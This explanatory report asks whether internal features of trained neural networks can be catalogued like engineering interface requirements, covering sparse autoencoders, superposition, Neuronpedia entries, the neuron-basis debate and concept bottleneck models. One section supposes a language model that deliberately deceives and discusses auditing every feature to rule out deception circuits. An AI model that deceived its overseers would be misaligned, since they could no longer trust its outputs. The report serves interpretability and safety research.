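# Can the internal features of a trained neural network be documented like engineering components?

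## What documenting an internal feature would involve

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate quantities that nobody specifies beforehand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an image classifier trained only to name what a photograph shows. To detect cars, the network had learned to represent windows, wheels and car bodies. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property like these as the network represents it internally. They can now extract very large numbers of features, and some publish catalogues of them.

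Engineers who build satellites or braking systems document the parts and what passes between them, so that someone else can check each part against a requirement. It is an open question whether this practice can extend to features that a network learns in training. Few people have debated this as a question about documentation. The relevant work comes mostly from requirements engineers, teams that maintain data for machine learning, and interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs. These groups sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

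### What an interface requirement contains

NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* defines a requirement as an agreed need, written as a "shall" statement. The statement must be clear and unambiguous, and somebody must be able to validate it at the level of the system where it is stated. An interface requirement applies to the boundary where two parts exchange something. For software, NASA's *Interface Design Description* recommends an entry for every data element that crosses such a boundary. The entry gives the element's name, unique identifier, data type, units, range of possible values, and accuracy. It also gives constraints, such as timing and whether anyone may update the element, and lists the parts that send and receive it.

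A bank's model for scoring loan applications might use the applicant's monthly income as one input. An interface requirement could specify that the application form shall supply gross monthly income as one decimal number in euros, that the number shall not be negative, and that at most 5 per cent of a day's applications may lack it. The team that maintains the form then knows to convert annual salaries before sending them. The team that maintains the model can assume that 3,000 means 3,000 euros a month, but has to decide what the model does with a blank. Testing takes a few lines of code that count the negative numbers and blanks in each day's batch. Software engineers call this kind of arrangement a contract, meaning that if a stated condition holds, a stated result follows.

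Those few lines of code cannot test what the number means. A file of annual incomes would pass, since they are also decimal, positive and mostly present. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to this kind of error. The interface documentation required metric units in a ground software file, but the file contained English units, and the people who modelled the trajectory took its values to be metric, as documented.

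Engineers also link requirements to the parts that fulfil them, a practice called traceability. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes its simplest form, a comment above a function in the source code that gives the number of the requirement behind it. Traceability is most useful for finding missing links, so reviewers check in both directions. A function with no requirement may be superfluous or add unwanted behaviour, and a requirement with no function suggests that somebody forgot to implement it.

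### Why input documentation is routine

For an input like monthly income, software does much of the documentation. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has a validation library that uses a schema, a file listing each expected input with its type, its permitted values and the minimum share of examples that must contain it. The library drafts the schema from statistics of existing data, and its guide strongly advises engineers to review the draft for anything the statistics miss. The bank's rule about blanks becomes one line in the schema, a minimum presence of 0.95, and TensorFlow's list of anomalies includes one for inputs that appear in too few examples.

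The guide's running example is an input for payment type. In a new batch of data, under 1 per cent of examples contain the value "Prcard", which is not in the schema. The library reports it, and an engineer either adds the value to the schema or repairs the data. Another check compares the training data with the data the model receives in use. In the example, the share of cash payments differs by about 4.4 percentage points, which raises an alarm because the limit is 1 point. *MLGuard* (2023) also proposes writing such conditions into a contract, in which the model's owners state how closely incoming data must resemble the training data, how to detect a violation and how to respond.

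All this is easy because somebody chose the quantity and named it before training. Euros exist outside the model, and anyone can read the value before the model runs. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a rubric of 28 checks for production systems at Google, begins by advising engineers to record their expectations about inputs in a schema, such as that an adult is surely between one and ten feet tall. It suggests that they may want to write these expectations down before looking at the data, to avoid anchoring on what happens to be there. Even so, in a survey of several dozen Google teams, no check in the rubric was in use at more than 80 per cent of them.

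European law will soon require some of this documentation. Under *Article 13* of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the instructions for a high-risk AI system must include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, so the rule covers the bank's income field. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the deadline for these systems is now 2 December 2027. Article 13 has no equivalent requirement for a model's internal quantities, although it does require, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.

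Image inputs are harder to document. An engineer can state that every pixel is a number from 0 to 255, but this is nearly useless because the requirements that matter concern things like pedestrians or wet roads, which no single pixel can identify. *RBT4DNN* (2025) treats the raw input space of image networks as uninterpretable and uses learned representations of glossary terms to find the inputs to which a requirement applies. So for images, even documenting the input relies on something a network learned.

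### Activations, neurons and directions

There is no standard form for documenting the inside of a network. Aravantinos and Diehl argued that engineers turn to neural networks when they cannot break a task into smaller parts that they could specify and write by hand. An internal part of a network therefore has no detailed requirement for a reviewer to trace it to, although aviation's software rules expect one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives a related reason these rules fit networks poorly, which is that data determine what a learned component does, rather than instructions as in a classical algorithm. Aravantinos and Diehl also held that nobody could yet interpret the role of a single neuron, and proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) called traceability for these systems nascent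 and described possible tools that would link examples in the data to representations inside the model.

A network computes in layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces one number, its activation. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each neuron produces one activation per token. All the activations at one layer, in order, form the activation vector.

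Writing one document per neuron would not work well, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in the paper's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An accurate entry for one of them would list unrelated things, and a reviewer who saw the neuron active could not tell which of them was present.

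Many researchers therefore look for features in directions rather than in single neurons. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and a feature is present to the degree that the activation vector points along it. A single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one axis.

Directions allow something that separate neurons do not. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, which for the sake of illustration are citations, dialogue and Korean text:

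| Feature | Direction | Activation vector when the feature is present at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |
| Dialogue | (0.6, −0.8) | (3, −4) |
| Korean text | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) |

Multiplying the matching entries of an activation vector and a feature's direction, then adding the products, gives the feature's score. For the vector (3, 4), citations score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, dialogue scores −1.4 and Korean text scores −3. If negative scores are set to zero, only citations remain, at the correct strength. The two neurons carry three features that can be told apart, although the first neuron takes part in all three and would be hard to interpret on its own.

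This scheme works well only if the features seldom occur together. If a passage contains both citations and dialogue, each at strength 5, the activation vector is (6, 0), and the reading for each feature is 3.6 instead of 5. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks use such a scheme on a large scale and store more features than they have neurons. Bricken and colleagues base this hypothesis partly on their earlier experiments with toy models, in which superposition arose during training when the useful features were rare in the data.

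Superposition cannot fully explain polysemantic neurons, as a small calculation in the same paper shows. In the example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common features that never coincide, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first feature or the second, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models without superposition. They concluded from this kind of reasoning, and from their failed attempts, that removing superposition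 would not give each neuron a single meaning.

### Three ways to get at a feature

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can look for its concept vector. Suppose she wants to know whether a pedestrian detector represents legs. She collects images with and without legs, runs both sets through the network and records the activation vectors at one layer. Then she fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to separate the two sets. The direction along which it separates them is the concept vector. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods of this family, including some that search for concepts the analyst hasn't specified. It uses the accuracy of the fitted model as a rough measure of how well the layer encodes the concept.

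The method is attractive for documentation because the name comes first, as it did with monthly income. But it finds only what somebody thought to look for. A clean separation also shows only that information about legs is available at a layer, not that the rest of the network uses it.

Attribution scores how much an input or an internal feature contributed to one particular output. Its best-known form is the heatmap, which colours the pixels of an image by how much they contributed to the decision. Schwalbe objects that heatmaps are local, each explaining one decision about one image, and that they give no insight into how the network encodes anything internally. A reviewer could not document a feature from heatmaps alone, but attribution becomes useful once another method has identified the feature to score.

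Researchers built most of the large catalogues with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that they train on the activation vectors of the network under study. It learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few entries. Each entry, called a latent, consists of a direction and a rule for when the latent is active.

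The rule belongs to the encoder. For an activation vector **x**, the activation of latent *i* is

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ)

where the vector **e**ᵢ and the number *c*ᵢ belong to that latent, **b** is a constant offset common to all of them, and the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation used above. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents' directions **d**ᵢ, each of length 1:

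**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts all these quantities to make a loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ.

For the two-neuron layer, suppose the dictionary holds the three directions from the table, each **e**ᵢ equals its **d**ᵢ, **b** = 0, *c*ᵢ = −0.05 and λ = 0.1. For **x** = (3, 4), the encoder gives 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 for citations and zero for the other two features. The decoder returns 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96). The squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.495, so the loss is 0.4975.

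Other activations would also rebuild the vector exactly. For example, strengths of 10 for citations, 5 for dialogue and 6 for Korean text add up to (3, 4), so there is no error. But the penalty is then 2.1, which makes the loss more than four times as high. The penalty therefore rules out the many descriptions that are exact but use more features than necessary. As a side effect, an SAE does best on this loss by slightly understating how strongly a feature is present. Citations at 5 and nothing else would be exact and simple, but the loss would be 0.5, slightly worse than 0.4975.

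Real cases differ from the toy example mostly in size. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They did most of their close analysis on a dictionary of 4,096. The researcher chooses both the dictionary size and λ. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number for judging whether an SAE was working, comparable to the test loss of an ordinary network, but found none that satisfied them.

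A latent has no name when training ends. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to label one, which is to show a language model the examples on which the latent is active, ask what they have in common, and use the answer as the label. The meaning is therefore inferred from the numbers, whereas the meaning of monthly income was fixed before the engineers checked the numbers against it.

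The loss also doesn't depend on what the network does next, so the effect of a latent has to be measured separately. Suppose a later step in the toy network computes an output score as twice the first neuron plus the second, which gives 10 for (3, 4). The citations latent has an attribution of 4.95 × (2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 9.9. The remaining 0.1 comes from the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to rebuild.

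An intervention tests the same thing directly. The researcher changes a latent's activation, puts the rebuilt activation vector back into the network and observes the output. Setting the citations latent to zero lowers the rebuilt score from 9.9 to 0, exactly as the attribution predicts. The two agree because the toy's output step is linear. Later layers of a real network are nonlinear, so an attribution at one activation strength can be a poor guide to the effect of doubling that strength. Hussein and colleagues use interventions to steer a language model, for instance by raising a latent for cats and reading what the model then writes.

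Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training does not use a feature's effects, because those effects can then serve as an independent check on the meaning suggested by the examples. They take no position on whether networks are in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An engineer can document features even if they are a convenient description, but would want to know if that is the case.

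### The fields of a feature record

A feature record documents one feature, and a catalogue is a collection of these records for one version of one network. The eight fields below adapt the parts of an ordinary requirements entry, like the one for monthly income, to an internal feature. They do not come from a standard, and later sections use them for comparison. The values are invented.

| Field | Monthly income | Internal feature |
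|---|---|---|
| Identifier and model version | Input 14 of the loan model, schema version 3 | Latent 1,207 of a named SAE, for one exact set of weights |
| Location | Sent by the application form, received by the loan model | Layer 6, with the direction as a list of numbers |
| Method and settings that found it | None: the bank chose the quantity | SAE with 4,096 latents, penalty weight, training data, random seed |
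| Activation condition | Gross income in euros per month, zero or more | The rule for when the latent is active, and a label such as "academic citations" |
| Effect on the output | Supports the estimate of what the applicant can repay | Change in the output under a stated intervention |
| Tested range | 0 to 50,000 euros, domestic applicants | English news and web text, up to twice the usual activation |
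| Known errors | Up to 5 per cent missing; some applicants enter net income | Active on some legal footnotes; silent on citations in Korean |
| Change history | Who changed the schema, when and why | Model updates since the record, and which tests somebody repeated |

The identifier has to include the model version because a direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only in relation to one set of weights, and you couldn't tell from the list that the weights had changed. NASA's glossary defines a baseline as an agreed set of requirements, designs or documents that can be changed only with formal approval. For a feature record, the baseline would have to be the trained network.

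An entry for an internal feature needs a field for method and settings, which an ordinary component's entry does not. Whether a latent appears at all depends on the dictionary size, the penalty weight and the seed (the number that fixes the random starting point of a training run), so a second team needs these settings to check the record.

The activation condition and the effect correspond to two tests that Bricken and colleagues set for a good decomposition. People should be able to describe when each feature is active, on varied data, and what changing it does later in the network, and the two descriptions should be consistent. The record also needs to include the range of data on which each field was tested. "Active on academic citations" may hold for the web text a team examined and fail on court judgments, much as the income field may hold for salaried applicants and fail for the self-employed.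 Their remaining test is that the features together account for a good part of what the layer does, which applies to a whole catalogue, so no single record can meet it.

Known errors are harder to document for a feature than for an input. A bank can in principle compare a stated income with a payslip, but a latent labelled "academic citations" has no equivalent record to check against. A reviewer can count how often the latent is active on text without citations, but a high count could mean either that the label is wrong or that the latent detects citations poorly.

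Without a change history, people may work from outdated documentation. According to NASA's lessons from the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, technicians correctly built the main wiring harness to documentation that nobody had updated after design changes, and engineers discovered the problem when they assembled and tested the spacecraft.

NASA's guidance would expect features and requirements to be linked in both directions, but the eight fields include no such link. An input gets its link when someone decides to collect it. A feature produced by training has none until a person adds one, for instance by connecting a bank's rule against using nationality to a latent that seems to track nationality. Most latents in a large dictionary correspond to no written requirement. This is normal for nearly every part of a trained network, whereas in ordinary software it is a sign that a part may be superfluous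 or harmful.

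## The view that every feature can be listed

If reviewers had a record of every feature in a network, they could check that none of them helps to produce a behaviour the network must never show. This is the most ambitious use of a feature catalogue, and it does not depend on linking features to written requirements. Anthropic's interpretability team made this argument in 2022, in the study of toy models that Bricken and colleagues later built on. The team was writing about AI safety, so the comparison with an engineer's parts list is this report's own.

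Testing cannot settle whether a language model will ever deliberately deceive someone, because nobody can try every input. The team's idea was to check every feature instead. The simplest claim to check would be that the network has no feature for deception, but a capable model will almost certainly have one, if only to follow the plot of a crime novel. The team therefore suggested a narrower claim about circuits. A circuit is a group of features together with the connections through which they compute something. The claim then has this form:

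For every feature *f* in the network, if *f* represents deception, then *f* takes no part in circuit *C*.

A record of one feature can be useful even when others are missing, but the claim that every feature can be listed is unproven as long as the list might omit a single deception feature. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for, because it would include the features responsible.

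Superposition makes such a list hard to compile. Without it, each feature could have its own neuron, and listing the neurons would list the features. An analyst could also find the features one at a time, removing each direction from the activation vectors and searching what remained. With superposition, this search can miss features. In the earlier layer with two neurons and three features, removing the citations direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves only the line along (0.8, −0.6). Dialogue at strength 5 now sits at 4.8 on that line and Korean text at −4. The next search finds one direction for both and leaves nothing to search, so the analyst ends up with two directions for three features.

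The team considered three solutions, which were to train networks that have no superposition, to extract a longer list of directions from a trained network, or to combine the two. All three looked very difficult for a serious model. The first would probably reduce performance, because a language model stores information about people who appear in fewer than one token in a million, and a neuron reserved for one of them would nearly always be inactive. Bricken and colleagues later abandoned the first approach and used the second.

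### From labelled neurons to millions of latents

Attempts to label the parts of a network in bulk predate this argument. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues scored individual units in image-trained networks against a broad collection of visual concepts. They gave each unit that matched a concept a label for an object, part, scene, texture, material or colour. They also tested whether single units matched concepts better than random mixtures of units did, because if they didn't, the units would be an arbitrary place to start a catalogue. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concluded that units are significantly more interpretable than would be expected of an arbitrary set of axes.

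Because people chose the concepts beforehand, this method has no label for a unit that represents something they left out. Bricken and colleagues avoided that limit by letting an SAE find the features first. They chose an SAE over more powerful methods partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access, and a catalogue would then include features the network doesn't use. For each feature in 90 dictionaries, they published example texts that activate it and its effects on the predicted next token.

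*Towards Monosemanticity* closely examines a few features that correspond to unmistakable sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. This choice made it possible to calculate how much more likely the tokens in each set were when the feature was active. The paper also argues that the typical feature in its main dictionary is interpretable, and that the features together explain a non-trivial portion of the layer. But the network had only one layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model.

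In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activation vectors from a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
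| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that ever became active. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of latents that never became active. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructed vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the original vectors.

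"Scaling Monosemanticity" sets out to show that a feature is specific, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. To measure specificity, another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded roughly 1,000 activations of a feature against its proposed description. The strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A feature for transport infrastructure is weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

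Templeton and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to describe, and say that the features do not represent the whole dictionary. They also found specificity easier to measure than sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. For the argument from 2022, sensitivity matters at least as much as specificity. A feature that is active only during deception, but in just half of all cases, would pass a specificity test, and reviewers who relied on it would miss the other half.

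The dictionaries contained features related to deception, power-seeking, security flaws in code and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent lying without telling lies. A reviewer would still have to trace the circuits such a feature belongs to before using it to predict what the model will do.

### Neuronpedia as a working catalogue

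The nearest thing to a public catalogue is Neuronpedia, an open-source website whose search covers 50 million latents and other vectors. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The site was partly a game in its first months, and Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 descriptions of neurons. Half of these descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's. The site turned to SAEs in early 2024. It held data on 11 models in March 2025 and now lists 40.

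Large companies and individual researchers both supply the dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the company's Gemma 3 models, and its announcement shows a model answering like a pirate after someone activates a set of pirate features. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026, according to Neuronpedia. David Chanin has contributed SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and he and Bartosz Cywinski have each contributed one for the Olmo 3 models. The list includes none of the leading closed models, such as Claude. Training an SAE requires access to a network's activations, so only the developers of a closed model can start a catalogue of its features.

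According to Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features*, an identifier consists of a model, an SAE and an index. For example, gemma-2-2b@2-gemmascope-res-16k:4397 is latent 4,397 of one SAE for layer 2 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The identifier has to include the SAE because index 4,397 in another SAE for the same layer would refer to a different latent.

Each latent has a page, called a dashboard, that shows the texts on which the latent is most active, how often it is active, and the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. Language models wrote most of the labels and also scored some labels out of 100. Visitors can vote on a label, propose another, leave comments, and enter their own text to see whether the latent becomes active.

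The entry for latent 4,397 on Neuronpedia can stand in for the invented record in the previous section.

| Field | Content of the entry | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and model version | Model, SAE and index | Yes |
| Location | Layer 2, in the state passed on to the next layer | Yes |
| Method and settings | Type of SAE, 16,384 latents, dataset, context of 1,024 tokens; no seed or penalty weight | Mostly |
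| Activation condition | "references to scores or evaluations in various contexts"; active on 0.051% of tokens | Yes, with no score |
| Effect on the output | The ten tokens it favours most and the ten it disfavours most; no result from an intervention | Partly |
| Tested range | 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from one dataset; no statement of where the label holds | Partly |
| Known errors | None listed | No |
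| Change history | The name of the model that wrote the label, without a date | No |

This entry is good but limited. The ten tokens that the latent promotes are all forms of the word "score", and the ones it suppresses are unrelated fragments with much smaller values. The label therefore matches the effect, which is one of the things Bricken and colleagues asked for. But such dashboards usually calculate the effect from the latent's direction and the network's output weights. This leaves out the effects of the layers in between, which make up most of the network for a latent as early as layer 2.

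The entry leaves the activation rule unclear. It lists the SAE's architecture as "jumprelu", in which a latent is active only above a threshold learned in training, but lists the activation function as "relu", in which the threshold is zero. An engineer who needed the exact rule would have to open the SAE's own files. If the activation rate comes from the listed passages, which contain about 4.7 million tokens, the latent was active on roughly 2,400 tokens. The entry does not record how many of those had anything to do with scores.

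Many entries contain less. Latent 2,878 of an SAE for layer 20 has three labels on Neuronpedia, each from a different language model and none with a score: "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". In the newer Gemma Scope 2, one latent is labelled "speed measurements", although the tokens it favours are mostly fragments of Persian, Russian and other languages with no evident link to speed. Another latent of the same SAE has no label on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia also has a page for a GPT-2 Small latent with no known activations. Far fewer than the 50 million searchable items therefore have anything like a complete record.

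The two empty fields are those engineers would fill in after a component had been in use for a while. People could report errors in Neuronpedia's comment sections, but the four entries above that show one have no comments. Few people are likely to work through 50 million pages by hand, so any systematic review would have to be automatic.

### Listing the neurons instead

An SAE is a trained approximation of the network, so its whole dictionary depends on how good that approximation is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that SAEs are unnecessary because the network's own neurons are already legible. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped assemble the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

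Part of the case concerns Inception v1, the image network with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in it in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

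He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture that other engineers had devised to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained network's last layer are. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, since the small versions should then have been full of arbitrary mixtures.

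This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because it changes one thing and controls for the obvious alternatives. It shows that the mess in Inception v1 was avoidable. The evidence on whether the same is true of language models is more tentative.

For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per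 cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated uses. An accurate record of the neuron would have to include both uses, and readers would need its training history to make sense of them.

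Cammarata acknowledges that the essay's percentages are imprecise, because they depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. The tools also make mistakes. One attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he notes that these samples were small. He advises readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

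In the 2022 experiments with toy models, superposition often produced neurons with one primary feature and several weaker secondary ones. Such a neuron looks clean to anyone who examines only its strongest activations, so a high share of clean neurons above a high activation threshold is compatible with superposition. Cammarata expects the inputs that activate a neuron weakly to be related to its main feature, as MAGA hats are to Trump, while under superposition they could be anything.

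Several groups took up these questions in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers found that most neurons had either one role in the network's computations or one that far outweighed the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

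In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name John in two unrelated settings, a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but its output has one simple description. An automated description of when it is active does not mention John. A reader would need the record's effect field to make sense of this neuron, and most existing labels describe only when a neuron activates.

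The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai tested how far the result on weak activations extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), it measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Templeton and colleagues needed fewer than 300 latents per token, but they covered only one point in the network and left a substantial part of the activation vector unexplained, so the figures are not directly comparable. A reviewer following one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 through its neurons would still have a very large number of records to consult. inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the 90 per cent estimate.

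### What a complete inventory would require

A list of neurons has a clear advantage over a dictionary because everyone knows when the list is finished. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, calculated from inneratom-ai's figures. The architecture fixes their addresses, so retraining the model doesn't change them. By comparison, one SAE for a single layer of that model has about 262,000 latents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already has a machine-written description for each of its 458,752 neurons.

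But a complete list of addresses is useful to a safety reviewer only if the descriptions are complete too. If 2 to 4 per cent of poles in the largest Gemma 3 were as obscure as those in Qwen3-32B, between roughly 50,000 and 110,000 poles would have no usable description, and the forbidden circuit might run through them. The weak activations would also have to be harmless. The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations would hardly affect it. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, contain no neurons of this kind and would need their own inventory. The list would also miss any important concept that exists only as a combination of neurons, each of which has some other description.

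Completeness is the harder part for the SAE version. The features that matter would have to be directions in activation space, and the dictionary would have to contain all of them, including rare ones, at every layer where they have an effect. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct would have to be irrelevant to the forbidden behaviour. Training the SAE again would also have to produce the same list, or one that reviewers could translate into the first.

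The reason for wanting a list was to cover inputs that nobody has tried, so either kind of list would have to remain accurate on them. Anthropic's team insisted in 2022 that an account of the network must hold for all the data it normally receives and for data unlike it. The results so far come from samples of text, mostly on models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it is reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer to the leading laboratories' own models, but points out that nobody outside those laboratories can tell whether it does.

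## The view that features should be fixed before training

Some researchers want to define internal features before training, as the bank did with monthly income. They choose the concepts, then train the network so that a separate unit computes each one.

Fixing features before training would help a feature record in two places. The activation condition becomes a requirement that the network can fail to meet, rather than a guess based on the texts where a latent was active. Training also needs examples labelled with the concept, and a reviewer can use more of these to count how often the unit is wrong and fill in the field for known errors. Few of these researchers had documentation in mind. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted a radiologist to be able to check whether a model had found a bone spur and correct it if it was wrong.

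### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model computes its output in two steps. The first part of the network maps the input, such as a knee x-ray, to a short list of concept values, *ĉ*₁ to *ĉ*ₖ. The second part computes the output *ŷ* from that list and nothing else. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept. They then add a term to the loss that pulls each neuron towards the correct value of its concept. For one training example, the loss is

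loss = *L*(*ŷ*, *y*) + λ[*L*(*ĉ*₁, *c*₁) + … + *L*(*ĉ*ₖ, *c*ₖ)]

where *y* and the *c*'s are the correct output and concept values, and *L* measures the size of an error. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the concepts count relative to the output.

Suppose a toy model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using two concepts, a bone spur and a narrowed joint space, each scored 0 if absent and 1 if present. The second part of the model computes the grade as *ŷ* = *ĉ*₁ + 2*ĉ*₂. One x-ray shows a narrowed joint and no spur, so the correct grade is 2. The first part responds to an artefact and gives 0.8 for the spur and 0.9 for the narrowing, so the predicted grade is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. With squared errors and λ = 1, the loss is 0.36 for the grade plus 0.64 and 0.01 for the concepts, or 1.01 in total. Nearly two-thirds of the loss comes from the false spur, so training corrects that mistake most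 strongly. A radiologist who recognises the artefact can set the spur to 0 by hand, which lowers the grade to 1.8.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained both parts of some models together, using the loss above. In other models they trained the parts separately, so the second part learned from the correct concept values instead of the predicted ones.

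| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade (root mean square) | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays but lowered it by two to seven percentage points on the birds. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the standard network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent.

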